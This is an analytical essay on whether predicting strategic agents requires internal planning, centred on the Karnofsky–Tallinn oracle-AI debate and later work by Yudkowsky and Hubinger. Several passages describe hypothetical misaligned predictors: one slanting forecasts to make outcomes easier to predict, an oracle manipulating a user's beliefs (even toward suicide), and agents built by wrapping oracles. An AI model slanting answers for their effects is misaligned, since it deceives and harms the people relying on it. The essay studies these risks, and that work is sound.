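# Whether predicting outcomes among strategic agents requires internal planning

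## What the question is, with a worked example

Some forecasts, unlike those of eclipses or tides, concern outcomes that depend on people, firms or machines that will respond to events, often including the very action the forecast is about. For example, a shop's earnings after a price cut depend on what its rival does after seeing the cut. To forecast those earnings correctly, a forecaster may have to work out the rival's best response, which is planning. So a system used only for predictions might have to plan on behalf of the agents whose behavior it predicts.

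Whether predicting outcomes among strategic agents requires internal planning bears on a debate about the safety of AI systems that only answer questions. Game theorists, economists and psychologists have also studied versions of the question, mostly without AI in mind.

### Terms

A *predictive query* is a question about what will happen, including what will happen if somebody takes a named action, such as "What will the shop earn if it cuts its price?" A *prescriptive query* is a question about which action to take to reach a stated goal, such as "Which price will earn the shop the most?" In an email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky wrote both as short programs. The predictive program takes data and a hypothetical action, runs a prediction function on them, and prints the result. The prescriptive program runs the same function on every possible action, scores each outcome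 by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score.

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. This is close to the definition in *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the AI safety debate. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for systems that may revise their own plans, edit files and use the web while they work on a query. A *predictor* is any system that gives probabilities for outcomes, such as a weather model or an oracle limited to predictive queries.

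A *strategic agent* is a person, organisation or machine that chooses its actions by considering what others will do. Its *best response* is the action that best serves its goal, given what the others do. *Planning*, or *search*, means choosing an action by comparing how well each option is expected to serve a goal.

Forecasting an eclipse involves no strategic agents, since the Moon will be in the same place whether or not anyone publishes the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges: a safe one, one under a cliff that sheds rocks, and one full of cobras. By watching, the traveller might learn that the rocks bring a 10 percent risk of death and the cobras a 20 percent risk of a bite. Those figures remain reliable because neither the rocks nor the cobras conceal their patterns from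 an observer. If an armed pursuer is on the far bank and can wait at any bridge, the danger at each bridge depends on where the pursuer expects the traveller to cross, which the traveller cannot learn by counting past rockfalls.

### The price cut

A shop currently earns 5, in arbitrary units, and is considering a price cut. Its one rival would see the cut and then either match it or keep its own price the same.

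| What happens | Shop earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Shop cuts, rival matches | 3 | 4 |
| Shop cuts, rival holds | 8 | 2 |

The predictive question is "what will the shop earn if it cuts?" If *p* is the probability that the rival matches, the expected earnings are 3*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 5*p*. The shop already earns 5, so the cut pays only if *p* is below 0.6. Whether the prediction requires internal planning depends on how the predictor gets *p*, and there are at least three ways to get it.

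A static predictor assumes the rival will charge the same price tomorrow as it did yesterday, whatever the shop does, so it sets *p* to 0 and predicts 8. A shop that trusted this prediction would cut its price and end up with 3 instead of the 5 it had before.

A solving predictor compares the payoffs in the rival's column. Matching earns the rival 4 and holding earns 2, so the rival's best response is to match, *p* is 1, and the answer is 3. This is a very small search, which evaluates two actions by their results and picks the one that best meets a goal (higher earnings for the rival). Game theorists call the general method backward induction. It starts with the player who moves last, finds that player's best action, treats it as settled, and works back through the game one move at a time.

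A counting predictor uses a record of past price cuts, without searching or using the rival's column. Rivals matched 180 of the 200 cuts on record, so *p* is 0.9 and the answer is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. This is close to the solving predictor's answer and also below 5, so a shop that trusted it would sensibly leave its price alone.

Whether 3 or 3.5 is the better answer depends on why the 20 rivals held. If their costs differed from this rival's, 3 is right. If rivals just like this one sometimes fail to notice a cut, or misjudge it, 3.5 is the better average, and the solving predictor has given no chance to something that happens one time in ten. The counting predictor has a different weakness, because its record describes only the conditions that produced it. If the rival's payoff from matching fell to 1, the solving predictor would switch to 8 at once, while the counting predictor would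 stay at 3.5. Economists know this kind of failure well from forecasts made before a change of policy.

All three have counterparts in real markets. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) reports interviews with managers about recent decisions, 57 of them about prices. Only 5 percent of the managers who had changed a price recalled weighing how rivals would react, though 18 percent thought they would do so next time. The questions were open-ended, so some managers may have weighed rivals' reactions without saying so. When the researchers asked other executives to explain the pattern, they mostly pointed to the low return on such thinking.

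They may have had a point. *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks*, a study of more than 400 product categories over four years, found that the most common response to a rival's promotion or advertising was passive. For an ordinary week's promotion, it is reasonable to predict that the rival won't react. That prediction would have been wrong on 20 October 2003, when the Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn cut its prices on more than 1,000 products. *Winners and Losers in a Major Price War* (van Heerde, Gijsbrechts and Pauwels, 2008) reports that the chain had prepared the move in complete secrecy. It cut the price of a large bottle of Coca-Cola from 1.23 to 1.12 euros, and within two days all the major competitors that sold the bottle had matched the cut or gone further.

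Ailawadi, Kopalle and Neslin (2005) made a rough comparison of solving and counting in *Predicting Competitive Response to a Major Policy Change*. They took Procter & Gamble's switch to "value pricing" as given, computed the price and promotion responses that would serve its competitors and a retailer best, and compared these with what the firms did. The computed responses had significant predictive power and did better than a benchmark based on reaction functions, which are statistical estimates of how firms react to one another's moves. This is one case, and it favours solving, because past records should be least useful when firms make a major break with past practice. The model also relied on past data, since its demand figures came from sales before the switch.

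### Four claims

Discussions of the subject tend to run four claims together. The example pulls them apart.

The *dependence claim* is that a correct forecast depends on other agents' plans and responses. It holds in the price cut example because the shop earns either 8 or 3, depending on the rival's reply. Cases where changing only a rival's incentives changes the outcome would support the claim, while cases where the rival's reply hardly matters would count against it. There are many of the latter. In most of the campaigns that *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* covers, the result depended mainly on consumers. The dependence claim also applies to the counting predictor, because its 0.9 summarizes what rivals chose.

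The *search claim* is that a predictor can get such forecasts right only by planning. Tallinn expressed the intuition behind it when he wrote to Karnofsky that predicting a world full of intelligent agents did not seem simpler to him than programming. In the example the claim is false, because the counting predictor gets close enough without any planning. A defender can answer that the predictor relies on search the rivals did, since 180 of them presumably worked out that matching paid, and the record stores their conclusions. That's a fair point about the rivals, but the search claim is about what the predictor has to do. The claim would gain support if predictors without search did well on familiar cases but badly when the payoffs changed, while predictors with search continued to do well. It would lose support if predictors without search did well on the unfamiliar cases too.

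The *goal claim* is that a predictor that runs planning comes to choose its own answers for their effects. The solving predictor does rank actions by a goal, but the goal is the rival's, and the predictor uses it only for one calculation. Nothing in it ranks the answers "3" and "8" by what the shop will do on hearing them. A predictor scored on its accuracy week after week might rank them that way, in a town where a quiet market is easier to forecast than a price war. It might report 1 for the cut, because the shop would then keep its price and earn an easily forecast 5. *Tools versus agents* raises a similar worry about a system that lists plans and keeps changing the list in view of how its readers will react. It would be evidence for the goal claim if a predictor's answers became less accurate and more effective once it had information about who would read them, and evidence against it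 if its answers to the same question stayed the same whether or not anyone would act on them.

The word "goal" is also used more loosely. LessWrong's entry on oracles reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that any system which picks out correct beliefs from the many incorrect ones is already an optimisation process with a goal. By that standard the counting predictor has a goal too, because it arrives at 0.9 rather than some other number. But so does every predictor that works, so having a goal in this sense doesn't help identify which predictors will slant their answers. It would take a separate argument to show that a system that aims at correct answers will also act on the world to get them.

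The *blurring claim* is that, for a capable enough oracle, predictive and prescriptive queries no longer differ in kind. Two predictive queries are enough to advise the shop. "What if it cuts?" gets 3 and "What if it doesn't?" gets 5, so the shop can choose the option with the larger number. Some AI agents choose actions this way. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent that learns to play games asks a language model what each possible action would lead to and compares the replies. The predictor in *EvoBelief* (2026) is instructed not to propose or recommend actions, but it must report whether a given action advances the user's goal or conflicts with it. A user could therefore get advice by submitting one draft action after another and comparing the reports.

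There are two arguments on the other side. The first is that a forecast leaves the goal to the person who asked, so a shop that cared more about winning customers than about profit could get the same forecasts of 3 and 5 and still cut its price. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, similarly distinguishes a world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, from an agent, which selects actions in light of an objective. The second is the number of possible actions. Albert Heijn could have put any selection of those 1,000 products on sale, which makes 2 to the power of 1,000 possible cuts, a number with 302 digits. A predictive query covers only one of these, while a prescriptive query has to account for them all somehow, which nobody can do by asking for forecasts one at a time.

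Game theory has always been used both to advise players and to predict what they will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the same solutions can do either, but must be tested differently for each use because people don't necessarily play as they should. Ailawadi and colleagues call their model's results "prescriptions" for the rival firms, then check them as forecasts.

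### What "requires" can mean

"Prediction requires planning" can be a logical claim that no predictor could give the right answers without search. The price cut shows that this is false, since a slip of paper with "the rival will match" written on it is enough to get the right answer, 3. The same method works for any finite list of cases, with one slip for each. The predictor only has to read the right slip, which takes no search, although whoever wrote the slips may have needed it.

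It can also be a claim about what is feasible with limited computation. If ten rivals reply in turn, each with two options, there are 1,024 possible sequences of replies, and with thirty rivals there are more than a billion. Each new set of payoffs would need a new slip. But plain backward induction also has to go through every sequence, so the large number of sequences does not by itself favour search over a rule of thumb that takes little computation.

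Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* uses the Rubik's Cube as a comparison. Anyone can check where a given sequence of turns leads, but finding a short solution is much harder. By his account, researchers took about thirty years to arrive at a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. Answering "What if the shop cuts and the rival matches?" is like checking a given sequence, because the result is already in the table. "What if the shop cuts?" doesn't specify the rival's action, so the predictor has to work it out. If the rival is a strong player of a hard game, that may be about as hard as playing the game. But the predictor only needs to find the move the rival will find, which may not be the best one, because the rival has limited computation too.

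Lastly, it can be a claim about what training tends to produce. A neural network trained on the 200 past cuts would be right 90 percent of the time if it always predicted a match, so it would have little pressure to learn anything more sophisticated. If it were trained on thousands of markets where matching is only sometimes profitable, a network that compares the rival's two payoffs should predict better than one that ignores them. But it might instead learn that big chains match and corner shops don't, and rely on that. Neither logic nor the amount of computation required determines which of these happens.

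So the claims need different kinds of evidence. Records of how markets and games turn out bear on the dependence claim. Proofs can settle the search claim as a matter of logic and put some limits on the computation required. Beyond that, we need to compare predictors that search with predictors that don't, and for the claim about training, we also need to examine the trained networks' internals. Testing the goal claim requires experiments that vary who will read a forecast while keeping the facts fixed. To test the blurring claim, we should measure how much work it takes to turn a good predictor into a good adviser.

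## The argument as made about oracle AI

The idea that a good predictor has to plan came up in a debate about whether a very capable AI system would need to act in the world or could just report its conclusions. In May and June 2011, Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued the point by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky thought such a system could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but doesn't drive the car.

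### Karnofsky's loop

Karnofsky and Tallinn had been corresponding for about a week when Karnofsky turned this picture into code, in the prescriptive program described earlier. It runs as follows:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take an action from a list of all possible actions.
3. Run a prediction function on that action and a fixed body of data, which gives an outcome.
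4. Score the outcome, and remember the action if it beats every earlier one.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list runs out.
6. Report the action with the highest score, along with forecasts of what it would lead to.

Karnofsky believed that only step 3 required more than people and computers could do at the time. He described the prediction function as a human-quality method of making predictions from data, running on better hardware.

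For the shop considering a price cut, step 1 produces "higher earnings are better", and the list has two entries. If the prediction function returned 8 for the cut instead of 3, no other step would catch the mistake, and the program would recommend the cut. Step 3 therefore has to include everything about the rival.

A programmer could put a second loop there to find the rival's best response, as the solving predictor does, and pass the result for the shop back to the outer loop. This inner loop is nearly a copy of the outer one, but nobody has told the program what the rival wants, so it has to infer the rival's scoring rule from the data. The program also uses the rival's best action only to complete a forecast and doesn't report it. If the shop could react to the rival's reply, the inner loop would need a third loop inside it to choose the shop's reaction.

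Five days before he wrote the loop, Karnofsky sent Tallinn the shorter program that prints one prediction for one named action. Restricting an oracle to that program removes the outer loop but not any inner one. A user who asked only for predictions could still get them from a program that plans on the rival's behalf. If the programmer instead filled step 3 with a record of 200 past price cuts, nothing in the program would plan. Karnofsky's code is compatible with both. Tallinn later complained that the prediction function was "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath.

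*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes Google Maps as scoring routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic. This example involves other people's choices, because traffic consists of other drivers who are also choosing routes. A map program can forecast traffic from records of how fast cars usually move along a road at that hour, without working out any one driver's plans. Those records would help much less if the driver were being pursued, like the traveller at the three bridges.

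The essay also shows that Karnofsky never denied that his system would plan. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action maximises some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in most or all modern software, and that a program has no reason to deceive if it isn't instructed to maximise anything through its summary. An inner loop doesn't undermine this argument as long as it only calculates. It matters more to anyone who hoped that an oracle limited to predictive queries would do no planning.

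### Predicting people with more skill than the predictor

Karnofsky suggested that his system might invent weapons and cure diseases without being able to improve its own code. Tallinn replied that either the system was safe only because it fell well short of people in some crucial ability, such as programming or predicting people, or it was a full oracle and seemed safe only because Karnofsky was imagining it doing narrow tasks. He concluded from Karnofsky's suggestion that the system fell short of people at programming and was therefore narrow. He wrote that such a system could make statistical forecasts about people but couldn't predict individuals, because it couldn't foresee what they would do in areas where they were better than it was.

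Karnofsky replied that people can't predict a given insect very precisely either, though they are much smarter than it. Predicting individual people precisely might be impossible at any level of intelligence, in which case failing to do it wouldn't show that a system was narrow.

Both could be right, since Tallinn claimed that a predictor needs a person's skill to foresee what that person will do, and Karnofsky claimed that the skill may not be enough. Some of the 20 rivals that held their price might have done so because a manager was ill that week, which planning ability would not reveal. But a rival's pricing manager might also think of a reply that the predictor never would.

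Tallinn stated the principle too strongly, though. A weak chess player can safely predict that a champion will beat a beginner without knowing the winning moves, and may even predict the champion's first few moves from a book of openings. The lack of skill matters when the forecast depends on the champion's exact move in a position that no book covers. Tallinn's objection therefore supports a narrower version of the search claim, about forecasts that depend on the details of a skilled choice in a new situation.

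On 21 June Tallinn agreed to assume that the system was better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming. This removed his objection, since people would no longer be better than the system at anything. It also meant that the system could plan at least as well as people could, whether or not its forecasts used that ability. Karnofsky still saw no danger in the prediction function. He wrote that a computer considering several courses of action has to estimate their results without performing them, as people do.

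Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's scenario as one in which the first general AI would be a system of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create a different kind. Tallinn put the probability of this below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent. The two did not resolve their disagreement, most of which Karnofsky attributed to differing intuitions.

### Yudkowsky's two arguments

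The 2012 reply to Karnofsky's essay by Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, is mostly about oracles that recommend plans. One of his criticisms was that a real planner doesn't go through a list of all possible actions. He would have started a program like Google Maps from A*, a search method that explores the most promising routes first, guided by an estimate of the distance left to go. Some faster versions guarantee only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest possible, so the route they find depends partly on their shortcuts. An inner loop that searches for a rival's reply would need shortcuts too, and if they differ from the rival's, it may find a different reply from the one the rival chooses.

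Yudkowsky also questioned the last step, reporting the answer. Suppose Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, outputs a warning that a player must move a pawn or lose the game. This warning is a forecast about a strategic agent, and Deep Blue produces it by searching through both sides' moves. If the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. Nobody can read that, so the program has to select what to show. Yudkowsky suggested that a formal version of "describe the consequences to the user" might have the system model the user, estimate how closely the user's beliefs would match the facts after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The system would then be planning its output for its effect on the user.

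He used a commenter's example to show how this could go wrong. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the user will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the user will then commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

The reporting problem doesn't support the search claim, because it also arises without strategic agents. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an oracle recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, for reasons that people can't check. Also, a program that prints a single number doesn't have to select an explanation. Yudkowsky's broader conclusion was closer to the blurring claim. He expected oracles and agents to be more alike inside than outside, since both would need a predictive model of the world and a way to locate the user in it.

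Yudkowsky (2023) later addressed prediction more directly in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting what somebody will write can take more ability than writing it. A GPT is a language model that learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Yudkowsky was answering a common view that this training could never make a model more capable than the people who wrote the text.

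One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a number followed by its two prime factors. Someone writing a line might pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model given "8,633" must find the factors to predict the rest of the line. Factoring takes more work than multiplying, and the gap widens quickly as the primes get larger.

Another example is a person who makes up nonsense words. Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but a predictor that gave "mongo" a 20 percent chance would need to have inferred a great deal about the speaker. In the usual training setup, a model's loss on a word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that word. At 20 percent the loss is 2.3 bits, and at one in a million it is 19.9 bits. A model can therefore keep lowering its loss long after it has learned to produce convincing nonsense.

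Yudkowsky concluded that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that the comparison means little without a standard of performance, because predicting text moderately well may not be harder than getting by as a person, even though predicting it almost perfectly is. They added that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to how close a particular network will get to it. The examples do rebut the view that models trained to imitate human text can't learn abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it, which is the view Yudkowsky replied that he had been arguing against.

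These examples give less support to the search claim. Factoring 8,633 is hard work that the writer of the text never did, but it isn't planning, because it doesn't involve comparing actions by how well they serve anyone's goal. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Yudkowsky added that it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way people do. If he is right, a model might forecast a person's plan by a different method from the one that person used to make it, and we could not infer the model's method from how hard the forecast is.

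### The argument step by step

Neither Tallinn nor Yudkowsky set out the whole argument in these texts, but their remarks fit together like this:

1. The result of an action often depends on how other agents respond. *Argued, and easy to show by example. This is the dependence claim.*
2. Those agents choose their responses by planning. *Assumed.*
3. A correct forecast therefore has to agree with the result of their planning. *Follows from 1 and 2.*
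4. In new situations, records of past behaviour are not enough to get that result. *Argued in part, by Tallinn's point about skilled individuals.*
5. The only other way to get it is to do the planning oneself. *Assumed.*
6. A predictor that forecasts well in new situations therefore has to plan. *Follows from 3, 4 and 5. This is the search claim.*
7. A user can get plans out of such a predictor with predictive queries alone. *Argued, since Karnofsky's loop is one way to do it.*
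8. Predictive and prescriptive queries therefore no longer differ in kind. *Follows only if nothing else separates them, which is assumed. This is the blurring claim.*

Step 2 is doubtful in ordinary markets. Few of the managers Montgomery and colleagues interviewed remembered thinking about their rivals' reactions. If a rival acts from habit, a predictor only has to match that habit. Step 2 is more plausible for chess champions or for supermarkets in a price war.

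Step 5 looks like the weakest. Some rivals put a sign in the window promising to match any price. A predictor that reads the sign can forecast how they will respond to a price cut that no shop has ever tried, without planning or any record of past cuts. Strategic agents leave a lot of similar evidence in contracts, public commitments and interviews. This evidence is less helpful when the agents have reason to hide their plans, as Albert Heijn did before its price cuts, or haven't made them yet.

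The blurring claim doesn't depend on the search claim, since the shop gets the same advice from the counting predictor's 3.5 as from the solving predictor's 3. Someone could therefore reject step 6 and still accept step 8. They could also accept step 6 and reject step 8, since a predictor might plan for the rival in every forecast and still leave the shop to decide what it wants and what to do.

### Three routes from forecast to advice

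The most direct way to get advice from a predictor is to ask for a forecast for each possible action and pick the action with the best forecast. Karnofsky's loop automates this. Tallinn warned that somebody could just as easily automate the acting. In his example, a trivial "master" program repeatedly asks the oracle what data to send over the internet to minimise atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky agreed that a predictor this good would be enormously dangerous, though he was more worried about a human user who wanted to control the world.

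Choosing actions by comparing their forecasts can also go wrong when every forecast is correct. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a powerful system that only predicts, which it treats as forecasting what a set of cameras will show. In an example from earlier work, a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the camera, so that the predicted picture is the same as if the diamond were still there. A user who always picks the action with the best-looking forecast may therefore pick one that only looks good on camera.

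On this route the user supplies the goal and either compares the options or writes a program to compare them. The predictor's forecast for each action is the same as if the user had asked about that action alone, so the predictor hasn't selected any answer for its effects. The procedure as a whole is planning, but the predictor does only part of it. The size of that part depends on how many forecasts the user would need, which is a question for the theory of computation.

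Forecasts and advice get harder to separate when the result of an action depends on what the asker does next. Suppose the shop could respond to the rival's matching cut by offering free delivery, which would raise its earnings from 3 to 6. If *q* is the probability that the shop thinks of this, its expected earnings from the cut are 3 + 3*q*. That is more than the 5 it earns now only if *q* is above two-thirds. The predictor needs a value for *q* to forecast what the shop will earn if it cuts.

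The predictor could estimate *q* from the shop's past behaviour, treating the shop as one more agent to forecast. Or it could assume that the shop will make its best reply, as chess programs normally do when they evaluate a move. The answer is then 6, but the predictor has to find the delivery idea to get it. A shop that receives only the number 6 may cut its price, fail to think of delivery, and earn 3. To make the forecast reliable, the predictor would have to include the plan, and it would then be giving advice.

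Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user gives a model an observation of a researcher starting a project and asks for an observation of the outcome a year later. To answer, the model has to predict what the researcher does in between. They also point out that such a model treats the condition in a query as evidence. Suppose the condition is that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that the move was to be near family, while a model with data showing that Hubinger grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake. Similarly, if the condition is that a shop has cut its price, a model might infer that the shop already had a good follow-up ready. Its forecast would then be right for the sort of shop that usually makes such cuts, but too high for a shop that is only considering one.

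The user can keep forecast and advice separate by specifying the follow-up. For example, the answer to "What will the shop earn if it cuts and then changes nothing else?" is 3. If the user leaves the follow-up open, the predictor can estimate what this shop would really do without comparing the shop's options on its behalf. A predictor that assumes the best follow-up does have to compare them, using a goal that it gets from the user or guesses. Even then, it picks the delivery plan because that plan earns the shop the most, regardless of what the shop might do after reading about it.

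A user can also ask what an expert would do or write. "What would a first-rate pricing consultant advise this shop to do?" is a query about what a certain kind of person would write, so it is predictive, but a correct answer contains a plan. Hubinger and colleagues based their main proposal on queries like this. They wanted models to predict the most useful things people would write, such as the results of AI safety research.

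They tried it on GPT-3.5, a recent model then but now several generations old. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), it continued with a statement that no single solution exists. They then relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, and the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at one.

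The example shows how much the answer depends on whose writing the model predicts. If nobody could solve a problem today, a correct forecast of what people would write about it today contains no solution, even if the model could find one. Similarly, a forecast of a consultant's advice should include the consultant's blind spots, though someone who just wants the best price would rather have advice without them.

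Of the three routes, this one makes a forecast most like advice. The user still supplies the goal by describing the client and choosing the expert, but no longer compares options. A real consultant would compare them, and the predictor must somehow reach the same result. A consultant also chooses words for their effect on the client, so an accurate forecast of the report will be persuasive too. The predictor outputs those words only because the consultant would probably write them.

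That difference is real but offers limited protection. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would. They consider it highly unsafe to have a model predict itself or another AI system, and propose that users have models predict only what humans would write.

### Incentives to build agents

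Even if forecasts and advice remain different in kind, people may turn predictors into agents. Gwern argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that there are strong reasons to do so. A forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, quotes the essay's central claim that AI systems limited to computing things for people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than more autonomous ones. The post contrasts this with Karnofsky's view that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, and treats his view as a fairly concrete prediction.

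Yudkowsky's 2012 reply gives some everyday evidence for Gwern's position. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. A trading program that waited for a person to approve each order would lose to the ones that didn't. Tallinn had similarly written in 2011 that competing groups would be under pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it very relevant, because the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such a system would probably win, whether or not the system modified itself.

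All of this concerns what people will choose to build, which doesn't affect whether a forecast is a kind of advice. The game-playing agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* runs Karnofsky's loop but executes an action instead of reporting it. Its designers added a goal, a comparison and the ability to act to the predictor. If Gwern is right that such additions make a system more valuable, then a predictor without them lacks something its users want.

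## What the theory of computation shows

Tallinn suspected that predicting intelligent agents is about as hard as doing their work. For agents that never make mistakes, he was close to right. Suppose somebody asks who will win from a given chess position if both sides play perfectly. The answer is a prediction and includes no move or plan. But anyone who could always answer correctly would have solved chess, because solving a game means knowing the result of perfect play from every position.

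Such a forecaster could also play perfectly. On each turn, it would run Karnofsky's loop on the legal moves, usually a few dozen, by forecasting the winner after each one and playing a move that leaves the opponent in a losing position. In chess, it would also have to forecast how long the win will take, to avoid moving from one winning position to another forever.

### Chess on boards of any size

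An ordinary chessboard allows only finitely many positions, so a big enough table could hold the right answer for each. The table would be far too big to build, but because it could exist in principle, complexity theory doesn't apply directly to ordinary chess. The theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so researchers study chess on *n* × *n* boards, with more pieces on bigger boards.

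Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win on such boards is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, for example in 2ⁿ steps or 2 to the power of *n*² steps. A problem in a class is complete for that class if fast programs can translate every other problem in the class into that problem, which makes it at least as hard as the others.

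The usual standard for "fast" is polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps. When *n* goes from 20 to 40, *n*³ rises from 8,000 to 64,000, while 2ⁿ rises from about a million to about a trillion. A theorem from the 1960s implies that the hardest problems in EXPTIME, including chess on large boards, can't be solved in polynomial time. Unlike most hardness results, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

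The EXPTIME result for chess depends on letting games run for a very long time. Under the 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A rule like this shortens games enough to put the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem that separates EXPTIME from polynomial time doesn't separate PSPACE from polynomial time.

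The claim that prediction requires planning has three senses, and the chess result partly supports only the one about limited computation. No predictor can quickly forecast perfect play from every position on large boards. This limit on time applies equally to predictors that compare moves and to those that use some technique nobody has thought of. It also concerns the hardest positions, so a predictor could still be quick on most positions that people care about.

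### Equilibria

Backward induction works for chess because the players take turns. If two shops must set their prices on the same morning, neither sees the other's price first, so there is no last move to reason back from. The standard forecast for such games is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random with probability one third. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

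Nash's proof gives no fast way to find an equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) showed that finding one is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, which explains why a fast method has been so hard to find. Their proof covered games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two players within months.

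PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, because of one particular counting argument. The argument can be illustrated with a town of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. If a street starts at a junction with nothing leading into it, the route from there must end somewhere, and a walker who follows it will reach the end. The difficulty is that the town may have 2ⁿ junctions, and the only map is a short program that gives the next junction. With *n* at 50, a route through every junction would take about 36 years at a million junctions a second. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) lists other problems of this kind, including finding market equilibria and dividing a cake so that nobody envies anybody else's slice.

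Unlike the chess result, this one depends on the unproved belief that PPAD contains hard problems. That belief would be false if P = NP, that is, if computers could solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), written in late November, puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96 percent. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, then raised it by a point when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that PPAD contains hard problems, because PPAD problems could still be easy.

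The refuted hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2 to the power of *cn* steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), only slightly slower than *n*. 3-SAT is therefore still far from easy, but researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many precise estimates of how long other problems take, and those estimates are now unsupported.

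The Nash result is weak evidence for the search claim. If a fast computer would need many years to find an equilibrium, the players won't find it in the time they have, so they probably do something else. The difficulty is then a reason to doubt the equilibrium as a forecast, and a predictor gains little by computing it. This also weakens the oracle argument's assumption that other agents choose their responses by successful planning.

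Some games have equilibria that are easy to find. When two players have exactly opposed interests, as a penalty kicker and a goalkeeper do, linear programming, a standard method, finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. In the equilibrium of the simplest penalty game, each player goes left or right with equal probability. The best forecast of a kicker who plays this way is therefore 50–50, and more computation cannot improve it.

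Forecasting is also difficult when a game has several equilibria. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. In one equilibrium only the first driver swerves, in another only the second does, and in a third both choose at random. Finding all three isn't enough to predict who will swerve. Knowing which driver has a reputation for recklessness would help more than further calculation.

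### How many questions a plan takes

One argument against the blurring claim was that nobody could ask for a separate forecast of every possible selection from Albert Heijn's 1,000 products. The strength of this argument depends on what the predictor can forecast.

A plan with five steps and ten options at each step can take 10⁵, or 100,000, forms. If the predictor can only forecast the result of a fully specified plan, a user who wants the best plan may have to ask about all of them. If it can also forecast the result of taking a named step and then letting a perfect player take over, the user can ask about each of the ten first steps, take the best one, and repeat this for the remaining steps, using 50 questions in total. If it can forecast which step a perfect player would take next, the user can get the whole plan with five questions.

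| What the predictor forecasts | 5 steps | 10 steps | *s* steps with *k* options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a fully specified plan | 100,000 | 10 billion | *k* to the power of *s* |
| Result if a perfect player takes over after a named step | 50 | 100 | *k* × *s* |
| A perfect player's next step | 5 | 10 | *s* |

Five is also the smallest number of answers that could work. Picking one plan out of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), and an answer with ten possible values provides at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

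The gap widens when a rival can respond. Suppose the rival also has ten options and replies after each of the user's first four steps. A complete strategy must cover every series of replies, with one decision at the first step, ten at the second, and so on up to 10,000 at the fifth. That is 11,111 decisions with ten options each, so the number of strategies has more than 11,000 digits. But the user doesn't need a complete strategy, and still needs only five questions if they wait for each reply before asking about the next step.

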